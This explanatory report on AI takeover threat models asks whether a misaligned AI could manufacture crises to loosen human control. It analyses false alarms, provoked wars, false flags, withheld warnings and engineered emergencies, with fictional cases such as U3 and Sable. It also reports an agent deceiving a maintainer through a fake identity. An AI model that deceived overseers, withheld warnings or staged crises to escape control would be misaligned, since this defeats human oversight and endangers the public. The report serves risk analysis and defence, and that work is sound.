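# Manufactured Crises and Whether an AI Could Create Its Own Window of Opportunity

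## What are capability, affordances and opportunity, and why are they separated?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain power over human affairs that people did not mean to give them and cannot take back. Researchers often discuss it under the wider heading of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of the evidence, uses that phrase for scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think it implausible, and others think even human extinction is a realistic outcome.

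The same survey lists three factors that would all have to be present: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that offers access and opportunity. The usual worry about propensity is that a system might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a misaligned AI exists and would take power if it could. Whether it could depends on what it can do, what it has to act with, and the state of the world when it acts. A capable agent might create favorable conditions rather than rely on luck, by starting or faking a crisis and acting while people are busy responding.

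Suppose an AI system works for a government ministry, where it answers email, schedules server maintenance and can rent extra computing power up to a monthly limit. If it tried to copy itself to machines outside the ministry in a quiet week, a security analyst would probably notice the odd traffic that afternoon. The attempt would have a much better chance in a week when a criminal gang's cyberattack had paralysed the government, even though the model and its logins would be the same. The analyst would be trying to get the payroll system running again, odd traffic would be everywhere, and the manager who signs off on new servers would be approving every request.

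Capability is what a system can do when it has good tools and tries its best. An affordance is a standing means of acting on the world, such as internet access, money or control of a machine. An opportunity, or opening, is a temporary state of the world in which an attempt to gain power is more likely to succeed than usual. These need separate terms because the system in the ministry starts both weeks with the same capability and affordances, and only the opportunity differs.

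### Capability, affordances and permissions

The most careful definitions of the first two terms come from people who wanted to know what an auditor of AI systems should check. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that "what the system can do" was too loose for the purpose and split it into three sets of possible behaviour:

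- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained model in cold storage, which nobody has loaded onto a computer, is still absolutely capable of holding a conversation.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that could browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
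- Reachable capabilities add whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. Their example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could, if it had a browser, find a calculator.

Contextual capabilities are a subset of reachable capabilities, which are a subset of absolute capabilities. Affordances, by their definition, are the environmental resources and opportunities available to the system for influencing the world. Adding affordances expands the system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. Training can have nearly the opposite effect. A model that learns from a fixed body of text may gain a great deal of absolute capability even though all it can do throughout training is predict the next piece of text.

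Capability in the plain sense is closest to the absolute kind. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin give a similar account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), where a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed at the task were it to "try". They also mention a related distinction in the philosophy of action between narrow and wide abilities. A pianist without a piano has only the narrow ability to play, because the wide ability also requires the means and the occasion.

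*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a later Apollo Research report, focuses more on what governments can do now. It observes that researchers have not agreed on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous. Settling these questions may take a long time, so the report sets aside the system's intrinsic factors (its capabilities and propensities) and works on three extrinsic ones.

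Deployment context is the combination of a use and a setting. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army and an AI that helps the same army choose targets share a setting, but only the targeting system is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context, where a malfunction would do severe damage and might cascade before anyone could respond. Affordances means nearly what it does in Sharkey and colleagues' work, and examples include the infrastructure to send email and the means to open cloud computing accounts. Permissions determine what the system is authorised to do through its affordances. An AI may have access to a social media site but be allowed only to read, or it may be allowed to post but be unable to because it has no connection to the site.

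In the ministry, skill at writing a persuasive message is a capability, the mail account is an affordance, and a rule that lets the system write to colleagues but not to outsiders is a permission. Stix and colleagues advise limiting affordances and permissions to what the task requires, and reassessing them at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes. A cyberattack on the whole government would presumably count as such a change, but someone would have to find time to do the reassessment during the attack.

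### Why separate them, and where the line blurs

The practical reason to separate the three factors is that different people control them. Developers can test a model's capabilities before release, and the ministry's technicians can remove an affordance, such as a login, in a minute. Nobody at the ministry decides when a gang attack creates an opportunity. Separating the factors also lets an auditor distinguish a powerful model with no access to other systems from a mediocre one with access to everything, and request different precautions for each. Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and affordances as "orthogonal" and recommend closer auditing as either one grows.

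Capability and affordances are "orthogonal" in the sense that they are separate quantities, but they can still rise together, as height and weight tend to. Sharkey and colleagues write that the two "may become positively correlated" in very capable systems, which are attractive to thieves and more likely to be able to copy themselves out of the laboratory. Either event would give the system affordances that nobody planned. They also imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal for talking to researchers. If it is capable enough, it may persuade them to give it internet access. Before it gets that access, its contextual capabilities are small but its reachable capabilities are large. Stix and colleagues similarly warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances or permissions.

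These arguments concern affordances. It is harder to discuss whether the same thing happens with opportunity, partly because authors disagree about where opportunity belongs. Stix and colleagues define affordances as including "opportunities for affecting the world", a phrase they take almost unchanged from the earlier paper. Read literally, this definition makes the paralysed government an affordance, because it is a feature of the environment that the system could use, and the system's contextual capabilities are larger while the paralysis lasts.

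Other documents divide these concepts differently. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, opportunity depends mostly on where people have deployed a system, including how critical the systems it touches are and what access and permissions it has. None of these features depends on whether there is a crisis. The report's example is an AI with cloud infrastructure, which has opportunities to replicate that a customer service chatbot lacks. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, lists access to tools under the same heading as the vulnerability of the surrounding social or ecological environment, so it groups a system's standing means with outside circumstances. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry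 out on its own with the tools and resources it has. By that definition, a system that loses internet access loses a capability, whereas Sharkey and colleagues would say it loses an affordance and, with it, a contextual capability.

The broad definitions are probably fine for someone deciding whether to connect a model to a power grid, since all of these things add to the danger, but they are less helpful for questions about timing. This report therefore uses "affordances" for standing means, such as a login that lasts until somebody revokes it, and "opportunities" for passing circumstances, such as a cyberattack. Some cases fall in between, such as a password that works for an hour or a software flaw that nobody has fixed in six years. A rough test is whether it would still be there in an ordinary week, which makes the password part of an opportunity and the flaw something closer to an affordance.

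An opening can also become an affordance. If the harried manager gives administrator rights to the ministry's AI during the attack and nobody remembers to revoke them, the system still has those rights after the attack ends. A short opening could therefore matter even if it were much too short for a takeover.

Whether an opening is usable also depends on the agent. The opening must be large enough for that agent to exploit with its own capability and affordances. The attack on the government is of little use to a chatbot that can only answer questions about parking permits.

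### When timing matters

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, defines two further terms for the point at which this becomes critical in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). The first, a decisive strategic advantage, is a position from which an AI would succeed in taking over if it tried. The advantage might belong to a single AI agent, a set of agents that could coordinate, or a set of agents whose separate attempts to gain power would together disempower people, quickly or slowly.

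The first critical try is the first time some AI has such an advantage. People are safe before then because the AI could not take over, but afterwards their safety depends on it choosing not to. They may not know when this happens.

A decisive strategic advantage depends on how strong an AI is relative to the world around it, so it can appear because the AI has grown stronger or because the world has grown weaker. A far more powerful successor to the ministry's system might fall just short of a decisive advantage in the quiet week and have one in the week of the attack, even if the model hadn't changed. The gang would then have unknowingly determined when the first critical try came. Carlsmith allows for such cases when he mentions that a war or a natural disaster could make attempts at power more attractive to many AI agents at once. (The "state of vulnerability" in Stix and colleagues is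 a more lasting condition.) It therefore matters a good deal whether the timing of such weeks depends on the AI.

### Openings from outside and openings from within

Economists call a cause exogenous when it comes from outside the system they are studying and endogenous when the system itself produces it. Suppose a burglar waits for power cuts, which darken a street three nights a year. Something outside him causes them, and neither his skill nor his motivation affects their timing or frequency, so they are exogenous to him. If another burglar cuts the power himself, the number of dark nights depends on what he knows about cables. Those nights are endogenous because he causes them at least in part.

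An event is endogenous if the agent or its mere presence helps to cause it, whatever the agent intended. For example, a burglar might accidentally short the power supply while climbing over a wall. His reputation might also cause a power cut, if the whole street installs floodlights against him and overloads the line.

Skill also helps the burglar who waits. He might learn to use the weather forecast to guess which night the lines will come down, or to pick locks fast enough to use a ten-minute power cut that would be too short for a beginner. He then gets more out of the same three nights, but his skill doesn't change when or how often the power goes out.

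In the ministry there are four cases to keep apart:

- A crisis found. The gang attacks for its own reasons, and the AI acts during the confusion. The opening is exogenous.
- A crisis worsened. The gang attacks, and the government would have recovered in two days. The AI has a part in the recovery and drags it out to ten. The attack is exogenous and eight days of the opening are endogenous.
- A crisis made. There would have been no attack, or no disorder of any kind, without the AI. The damage is real and the AI caused it, directly or by getting other people to act.
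- A crisis faked. The servers are working normally, but officials have seen convincing evidence of an attack and respond as if it were real. The opening consists entirely of their response.

A manufactured crisis is one that an agent deliberately makes or fakes to use the response to it. An AI that took advantage of a blackout it had caused by accident would not have manufactured the crisis, because it didn't cause the blackout deliberately. An existing crisis that an agent has worsened is probably the hardest case to recognise from outside, since an investigator would have to know how long the crisis would have lasted without the agent's interference, and recoveries run late for many innocent reasons.

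The main question is whether raising an agent's capability, with its starting affordances held fixed, changes how often it meets a usable opening, and if so, how much of the change comes from openings that would not otherwise have existed. Affordances have to be held fixed because an AI that receives more logins along with more intelligence might meet more openings on account of the logins. They are fixed only at the start, since a capable system may acquire more by its own efforts, and that is part of what its capability does. Hardly anyone would dispute that a more capable AI can exploit smaller openings, so more of the world's ordinary crises become large enough for it to use. The dispute is over whether capability also changes the supply of openings, so that there are more crises, longer ones, or more convincing false alarms than there would have been with a weaker system in the same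 place.

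## Which arguments about AI takeover assume that crises come from outside?

People who write about AI takeover rarely claim that crises are independent of AI. More often, they introduce a war or a cyberattack partway through an argument about something else, without saying what caused it. Some arguments contain no crisis. When there is one, a reader can see what the argument assumes by finding the step where the crisis enters and checking whether any earlier step caused it.

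### Christiano's period of vulnerability

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world that hands more and more of its work to AI systems, some of which turn out to seek influence for themselves. He contrasted this with the familiar picture of one malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. Training might not weed out influence-seeking systems, because they would have good reason to perform well in it. For a long time they would gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Now and then one would fail badly (an automated corporation might run off with the money), and people would deal with each failure as it came.

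Once the world depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, influence-seeking systems have less reason to go on behaving well, since they stand to gain more from controlling what is left after a catastrophe. Christiano expected the catastrophe to come "during some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

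One of his reasons is that such a period would be the first moment when recovery is impossible. Suppose, for illustration, that society has 100 units of capacity to recover from disasters, growing dependence on machines uses up 5 units a year, and a mass failure of automated systems takes 50 units to recover from. In peacetime, recovery becomes impossible after ten years. A war that ties up 20 units would make it impossible after six. If such a war breaks out in year seven, the catastrophe can happen then, and most observers would blame the war, even though dependence on machines had used up more capacity.

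Whether a war makes a difference depends heavily on the speed of the decline. If dependence uses up 20 units a year, the wartime limit is one and a half years away and the peacetime limit two and a half. A war then matters only if it falls in the year between them, whereas in the slower case it could fall anywhere in a four-year period.

Christiano's other reason is that crises supply the local shocks that start a cascade. Automated systems tend to work well in conditions like those they were trained in. A shock takes some of them outside those conditions and they fail, which makes the disturbance larger and disrupts more systems. Suppose an earthquake closes a port for a week. The automated freight systems weren't trained on a closure of that port, so they send every ship to the same alternative harbour, which jams. Automated lending systems detect the missed deliveries and cut off the shippers'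 credit. A month later goods still aren't moving, and the automated systems have caused most of the delay after the first week. Christiano also expected frightened people to make things worse.

The trigger therefore comes from outside, but much of the crisis develops from within, and no AI has to plan it. Some of the failing systems might be taking advantage of the confusion, while others are simply broken. Christiano thought the result might be hard to tell apart from an ordinary breakdown of a complex system. The main difference, in his view, would be that people were left afterwards with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

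This argument about timing applies to any large enough shock, even one that AI helped cause. The essay mentions near the beginning that the problems it discusses would interact with instability caused by rapid progress. A war between two countries over who controls advanced AI would be partly endogenous, because the AI's existence would have helped cause it. But the essay's examples are wars, natural disasters and cyberattacks, so readers will probably picture events that arise independently of AI and that an AI waits for.

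The essay also describes a version with no visible catastrophe. As armies, police forces and government offices become more automated, leaders come to depend on systems they don't understand. One day a general gives an order and nobody carries it out. The government's attempts to respond rely on the same systems and fail too. Human control could end this way without any other crisis. Christiano added that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true, so his period of vulnerability is best read as a guess about timing, and his wider argument could hold without it.

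### What would make many systems act at once?

The 2019 essay leaves open why separate AI systems would turn on people at the same time. Christiano (2023) gave a fuller answer in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers. He described a world where AI systems run factories and investment firms, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. If a single system misbehaves, the others stop it or report it, so seizing power is a reasonable strategy for one system only if it expects the rest to do the same. Christiano compared this to a revolt or a coup. There are two stable situations, one where every system behaves because it expects the others to, and one where none of them does.

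He suggested three things that could tip the world from the first situation into the second:

- "Exogenous shocks" could reduce human control. In a hot war, for example, people would find it harder to notice problems and step in, and strange behaviour would have more cover.
- A few systems might decide that a takeover would probably succeed and start acting on it. The world would then look less under control, which would persuade more systems, and so on.
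- Systems might deliberately signal to each other that the time had come.

Of Christiano's three routes to AI takeover, only war comes from outside, and AI systems produce the other two by themselves. He called war "a very salient option" and described it as "exogenous", which is the plainest statement in any of his arguments that a crisis could come from outside. He also thought that the peaceful situation would become less stable as AI systems grew stronger, because fewer defectors could show the rest which way things were going. It may take a war to start a takeover that needs nine in ten systems to join, but a rumour might be enough if it needs only one in twenty.

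Joe Carlsmith separated these possibilities more carefully. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* divides a decisive strategic advantage into four kinds:

- Unilateral: one AI agent has the advantage without help from any other.
- Coordination: a set of AI agents has it jointly, and they are able to work together.
- Short-term correlation: nearly all humans would lose power if some set of AI agents all sought it within a fairly short period, even without coordinating.
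- Long-term correlation: the same would happen if the agents' attempts were spread over a fairly long period.

Carlsmith roughly counts copies of a model as a single agent if they share the same goals for the world and the same lineage, so a million copies of one system could hold a unilateral advantage. He thinks people could prevent such an advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one agent, but doing so may require other powerful AI agents, which together could hold a coordination advantage.

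The four cases depend on an outside crisis to very different degrees. An agent that already has a unilateral advantage can act at any time. Agents that can coordinate can agree on a date. Attempts spread over years don't have to coincide, although the gaps between them give people time to respond. If one AI escapes in one country and another escapes elsewhere six months later, people have those six months to deal with the first.

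Short-term correlation is different because something has to make the attempts happen at about the same time. If success required every agent to act at the same instant without communicating, it would almost never happen. The risk grows as the period in which they can act gets longer, and it grows faster if they share a reason to act. The war or natural disaster Carlsmith mentions, or any other breakdown of the social order, would give them one.

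Suppose 200 misaligned agents work for different companies, and each would try to seize resources if it thought its chance of success was above 30%. Normally each puts its chance at 10%, so none tries. Then a war distracts the people who watch them, and each puts its chance at 40%. All 200 try in the same week, though none knows the others exist.

This is why Carlsmith considers a short-term correlation advantage harder to prevent than a coordination advantage. Developers can hinder coordination by closing the channels through which AI agents communicate, but the agents could still all read the same news. A reader commented on the essay that the external event "could be practically anything", as long as enough agents took it as their cue, so it wouldn't have to weaken anybody. But the agents would need a shared idea of which event counted, and a war would be an obvious one.

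Carlsmith then describes a second source of correlation, in which the crisis comes from an AI. One agent visibly tries to seize power, which could change the other agents' incentives. The attempt might itself cause the heightened vulnerability. The other agents might fear that people will catch the first mover and tighten the controls on every AI, which would give them more to lose by waiting. They might also join in to get a share of the spoils if the first mover wins.

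The first mover creates its own crisis, but for the 199 other agents that crisis comes from outside, just as a war would. Whether an opening is endogenous or exogenous depends on the agent. Each of the 199 would have an opening it did nothing to create, even though AI systems as a group were entirely responsible for the crisis. An argument about a single agent can therefore treat crises as given without implying that there would be just as many crises with fewer or weaker AI agents.

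The remark about precipitating the vulnerability is only part of one sentence, and Carlsmith doesn't say whether the first mover meant to cause disorder. He may have had in mind just a clumsy grab for power that leaves everybody confused, and crises that an AI makes on purpose need more explanation than that. Still, the remark shows that Carlsmith doesn't assume independence. His essay cites Christiano's 2019 passage in a footnote for the outside shocks, so the two lists of wars and disasters shouldn't count as separate judgements that crises come from outside.

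### A model without a crisis

Stix and colleagues include no war or disaster in their model, yet they still expect society to end up in a "state of vulnerability", where an advanced AI system has the capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself. They compare this state to a powder keg, which can stand for years and needs only a spark to explode.

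They describe two ways the vulnerable state could come about. In one, people give a system wide access because it is useful, because they have misjudged it, or because their competitors are doing the same. In the other, AI systems create the vulnerability by getting around the limits placed on them, for instance by exploiting a security flaw to gain resources that nobody meant them to have. This second route is clearly endogenous, but it produces lasting access, which makes it closer to acquiring affordances than to creating a temporary opening.

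The catalyst in the report is a malfunction in the AI system. It may be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", where a system with no bad goals breaks. The example of a pure malfunction dates from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models. When users asked about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", a model might explain the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare that the model had never learned to use it. The fault did no harm, but nobody had predicted it. Stix and colleagues argue that developers can't rule out such unforeseen faults in a system that runs a power station.

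The argument then is that the risk recurs. A vulnerable society may go a long time without losing control, either because its safeguards hold or because a system is still accumulating resources. But every change to the system, its access or its surroundings changes the risk and creates another chance of losing control. If each change carried an independent 1% chance of a disastrous malfunction, a hundred changes would carry a 63% chance of at least one. The report gives no such figures and says only that most paths eventually lead to a loss of control. If the chance per change were small enough, that might take centuries.

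The model works less well for an AI that is misaligned and patient. Such a system has been misaligned since training, so something else must determine when the loss of control happens. The report calls this delay a "suspended" loss of control but doesn't say much about what ends it. A crisis is an obvious candidate, and would fit easily into the model as another change in the system's surroundings. The model doesn't specify what causes such changes, so the AI itself could cause them.

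### What Christiano says now

Christiano's recent forecasts are much more urgent than his essay. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development goes ahead as fast as possible. In an interview published the following week (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, companies will build superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year.

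The scenario behind these numbers starts inside an AI company. In the mathematician Olle Häggström's summary (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, 2026), AI systems speed up AI research until a swarm of rogue agents gains effective control of the company that built them. The agents copy themselves out of the company, billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure, and they then overthrow the US government. The summary includes no war, earthquake or criminal gang, and the AI systems become strong enough to win against a world in its normal condition.

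*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" in just a few months. If the balance of power shifts that fast, an AI that could win during a war may be able to win without one only a few weeks or months later. A war would have to start within that period to matter. Christiano already allowed for this in his 2019 essay, where he commented that fast enough progress would make his expectations look more like the familiar story of a sudden takeover by one system.

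A war is also more likely to start in that gap if AI is the reason for it. Christiano worries that a foreign power could steal an advanced system. Gibbs reports that one of the most likely ways he sees to reach "an extremely bad situation" is for the United States to decide that further development is unsafe after an adversary already has the technology. American leaders would then have to choose between continuing work they think is dangerous and stopping while a rival carries on. Although the rivalry comes from outside the AI, the AI's value would be the reason for the theft.

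The lectures also describe a crisis that an AI makes worse on purpose. Christiano imagined a government taking drastic action to shut down AI, and an AI system responding by creating "confusion about what is happening". A person on the street couldn't tell whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or the technology companies were abusing it. The system could also recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. In this scenario, the emergency starts when the government tries to regain control because the AI is dangerous, and the AI then makes the government's response slower and less certain.

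Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts a small real case that Christiano could point to. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. It then used a second, fake identity to persuade the project's maintainer that the request was reasonable. Misleading one maintainer is a much smaller feat than confusing a country during an emergency, but the method is similar.

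In the table, "asserted" means that the author explicitly says that the crisis comes from outside, and "implied" means that only the choice of examples suggests it.

| Argument | Source of the crisis | Independence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, sudden version | A war, disaster or cyberattack, which failing automated systems then compound | Implied for the trigger |
| *What failure looks like*, quiet version | No crisis beforehand | Not needed |
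| Christiano, 2023 talk | An outside shock, a cascade among AI systems, or signals between them | Asserted for the shock only |
| *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, common shock | A war, disaster or social breakdown | Implied |
| *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, first mover | One AI's visible attempt to seize power | Not needed |
| Stix and colleagues | No crisis; a malfunction sets off a lasting vulnerability | Not needed |
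| Christiano's 2026 scenario, in Häggström's summary | No outside crisis; rogue agents take over their own company | Not needed |
| Christiano's 2026 lectures, as Gibbs reports them | A government's attempt to regain control, which an AI then confuses | Not needed |

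## In what ways could an AI create an opening, and where does each way fail?

To create an opening, an AI has to cause a harmful event or make people believe in one. Institutions then have to respond in a way that loosens some constraint on the AI. The opening lasts as long as the constraint stays loose.

In the ministry, the AI might raise a false alarm about an intrusion, leading the security team to declare an emergency. To get replacement machines running quickly, the team suspends the rule that a manager must approve every new server. For three days, the AI can rent servers without anyone questioning it.

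Even a perfectly convincing alarm can fail to create an opening, because the response may restrict the AI further. The security team might cut the ministry off from the internet, cancel every password and hire outsiders to read the logs. Everyone would be frightened and distracted, but the AI would be able to do less than in an ordinary week. A crisis creates an opening only if the response loosens restrictions on something the AI needs, and most responses loosen some restrictions while tightening others. A wartime government, for example, might rush new drones into service and post guards at its data centres on the same day.

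Crises may loosen control over AI in particular. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a few people could use AI to seize control of a country, predicts that AI would get less scrutiny in a crisis. The threat of war could push armies to deploy AI systems before vetting them properly, and a pandemic or natural disaster could lead a head of state to deploy them under emergency powers with little oversight. This is a forecast, and the report is mainly about leaders who want AI systems loyal to themselves. But a rushed deployment would also help a misaligned AI if that were the system the army deployed.

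An agent can try more than once, but each attempt risks exposure. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a usable opening, a 20% chance of exposing the agent, and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that keeps trying until one or the other happens gets its opening one time in three. Trying more often doesn't improve those odds, but halving the risk of exposure raises them to one in two. An agent that waits for an outside crisis avoids this risk, so waiting may be the better plan if such crises come often enough.

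### Provoking a real conflict

Provocation works best on people who are already close to fighting, so an AI would have a hard time starting a war between Spain and Portugal, for example. The AI needs two parties that suspect each other and a way to reach them through a channel that their decision-makers trust.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several conditions that would make this easier between the United States and China. Governments can't count AI systems the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge who is stronger and both may expect to win. A hidden cyberattack might have weakened one side without its knowledge. During a crisis, leaders would have to make quick decisions from huge streams of AI-generated data, while third parties could add deception and propaganda. The paper is about miscalculation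 between states, but a misaligned AI could be one of those third parties. The paper also gives reasons for hope, since advanced AI might supply better information, help monitor arms agreements and correct human misjudgement.

The provoker doesn't control how far the conflict escalates. A skirmish that ends in a week may free nothing useful, and a nuclear war could destroy the power stations and chip factories that the AI depends on. Each side also knows what it didn't plan, so one frank phone call between them might reveal that somebody has been lying to both and give them a common enemy. They may not have much time to talk, though. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on defence planning, warns that hostile activity below the level of open war could, with AI, turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between.

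*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), a work of fiction by the AI safety researcher Clymer, describes a provocation in detail. An AI called U3 has a weapon that could devastate society, but it expects the surviving armed forces to fight back, so it wants the United States and China to weaken each other first. It plants forged intelligence that convinces the CIA that China will invade Taiwan in three months. It also feeds Chinese leaders a forged report that the United States is planning a strike on China's AI supply chains. They believe it partly because American forces in the Pacific have grown and American munitions production has risen, a build-up that the first forgery seems to have helped cause.

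U3 then imitates a commander's voice and orders an American ship to strike a Chinese base. Within two weeks, both countries have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles.

Even in this story, people make some of the most important decisions. The president, surprised by news of the strike, could admit that it was a mistake. Instead he decides that war was probably coming anyway and that this is a chance to set China back, and Congress authorises force. U3 also hopes for a full-scale nuclear war, which doesn't come. National security officials are suspicious of how the fighting started, and nuclear escalation looks less and less likely. Nobody has identified U3 at this point, so even suspicion can limit what a provoker gains.

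U3 needs extensive secret access before it can start any of this. It already controls the machines in its developer's data centres and has copies running in Chinese, Russian and Israeli ones. It is monitoring both sides' intelligence, has broken into government messaging apps and has blackmailed Chinese officials. Clymer writes, well before the story reaches the war, that humanity has already lost. U3 expects to win without the war and starts it to improve its odds, so the episode isn't an example of a weak agent gaining power by manufacturing a crisis.

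### Fabricating evidence

Faking an emergency can be much easier than causing one, because the emergency doesn't have to happen. But officials check. If the ministry's AI forges a report of an epidemic, somebody will phone a hospital and learn that it has no patients with the disease. To keep officials convinced, the AI would also have to control the phone line or the hospital's records, and each further check it had to defeat would be another chance for exposure.

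A fabricated crisis therefore tends to have a time limit. If officials take one day to suspend the normal rules and three days to discover that nothing is wrong, the opening lasts two days at most. There is no damage to repair, so they can restore the rules immediately, and they will want to know who fooled them. Fabrication suits an agent that needs only a short opening, perhaps to gain something that outlasts it, such as administrator rights that a harried manager forgets to revoke. But that depends on the manager forgetting, which the AI doesn't control.

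Some false beliefs become true because people hold them. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by looking inevitable, which discourages opposition. In one of its imagined scenarios, most of an army's personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers hack it, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad military support and is already over. By the time a sceptical colonel has checked this claim, enough of her colleagues may have given in to make it true.

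The conspirators in that scenario are human, but a misaligned AI adviser could send the same message without a hacker. The plan works because everyone consults one source. Forethought recommends that armies use several independent AI providers, mainly to guard against AI systems with secret loyalties, but this would also let the colonel consult a different AI.

### Staging a false flag

To pull off a false flag, an agent has to be able to carry out or stage an attack, know what investigators will look for, and have a suspect with a believable motive. The agent can shape the evidence, but it can't make a government retaliate before the investigation is finished.

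*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that AI could make it impossible to say with confidence who was behind an attack. Because of launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics, a nuclear attacker can't currently expect to escape blame, but the paper suggests that AI might change that.

In a false flag, poor attribution would make it easier for the real attacker to hide but harder to frame anyone else. Once investigators know that an AI could have forged all the evidence, evidence pointing to Moscow proves much less. The AI needs them to confidently blame the wrong party, but uncertainty might make them suspect everyone, including AI systems. The accused also has a strong reason to expose the fraud, and if the accused is a state, it has an intelligence service to help.

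Forethought describes a pretext of this kind, but only in one sentence of an imagined scenario. A head of state uses his AI systems to launch a devastating cyberattack on his own country's critical infrastructure, the blame falls on a foreign power, and he invokes emergency powers. By then he has put all frontier AI development under a new agency and has sole access to a huge AI workforce, which has helped his party win landslide elections. The scenario illustrates how existing ways of seizing power might work with AI, but the report doesn't discuss how the false attribution would survive an inquiry or how likely such a plot is.

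Forethought also suggests that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they happened to have the chance. If so, making dangerous capabilities harder to access could prevent most coup attempts, but it would do less to stop someone willing to create their own opportunity.

A head of state who stages an attack also controls the response, because he declares the emergency and receives the emergency powers himself. A misaligned AI that staged the same attack would usually lack that control. The powers would go to a person, who might use them to deploy more AI without review or to switch off the data centres. The AI would have to predict which the person would do, or already have strong influence over them.

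### Withholding a warning

An AI trusted to watch for threats may be able to cause a crisis by withholding a warning. Suppose criminals make twelve serious attempts a year to break into the ministry's network. The AI normally reports all twelve, and the security team stops eleven. If the AI doesn't report one of those eleven, two attacks succeed that year instead of one. The additional attack would have failed if the AI had given its usual warning, so the opening is endogenous even though the criminals had their own reasons for trying.

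This route requires very little money, access or forged evidence, but the AI needs a trusted position and has to recognise a serious threat before anyone else does. It can use only the threats that happen to arise, so it has little control over the timing or the damage. A human analyst may notice the threat it has chosen, and an attack bad enough to paralyse the ministry might also wipe the server the AI runs on.

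A deliberately withheld warning is harder to expose than a forgery because it looks like an ordinary mistake. The logs may show that the system received signs of an intrusion but not why it failed to report them. Investigators could run a second, independent monitor on the same data and compare the results. Because one suspicious miss would be weak evidence, they could also look for a pattern, such as a system that catches nearly all other threats but keeps missing those that lead people to give it more freedom.

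The AI's plan can also fail without anyone suspecting the AI. After a disaster, people tend to replace a warning system that didn't warn them. The ministry might buy a different monitoring system and revoke the AI's access just because the AI seemed incompetent, and the AI would then no longer be in a position to exploit the crisis.

### Creating a problem that only the AI seems able to solve

An AI could cause a problem that people think only it can solve. They would then give it resources deliberately, rather than just failing to watch it, as a distracted security team might. They would also be less likely to tighten restrictions on the AI, since doing so would delay the solution. This approach fails unless the AI can cause the problem and conceal its part in it, people already trust it with problems of that kind, and no rival can offer a comparable solution.

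*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction, and it tells a story like this. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer and worries that somebody will build a competing AI. It sabotages other companies, but some military laboratories work on networks it can't reach. It wants to weaken human control without wrecking the data centres and power supplies it still needs.

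Sable therefore arranges for an engineered virus to spread. The infection feels like a mild cold, but about a month later it causes several kinds of cancer. Existing drugs are scarce and treat only some of these cancers. A public model called Sable-mini can propose a personal cure after analysing a patient's genome for an hour, so humanity devotes all the world's GPUs (the chips that run AI systems) to running it. Within a week, researchers also halve the time it takes per patient.

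After six months, a tenth of the world's population has died, and the shortage of workers has ended resistance to automation. The cancers begin to return a year later, so people can't go back to doing without Sable, and the opening created by the emergency becomes permanent.

Sable also has someone else to take the blame. The virus emerges from a virology institute, and the authorities arrest a researcher there. He says his AI suggested making a beneficial virus, but the logs show that it repeatedly warned him against the plan.

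Like U3, Sable starts its crisis from a strong position. It has its own hidden cluster of 2,000 GPUs, and its copies in large companies are working together. It has secretly replaced Sable-mini with a version it designed, so it already controls the AI doctor the world trusts. It has also built the specialist that designs the virus, a version of itself that the book describes as "lobotomized so as to follow orders" (quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

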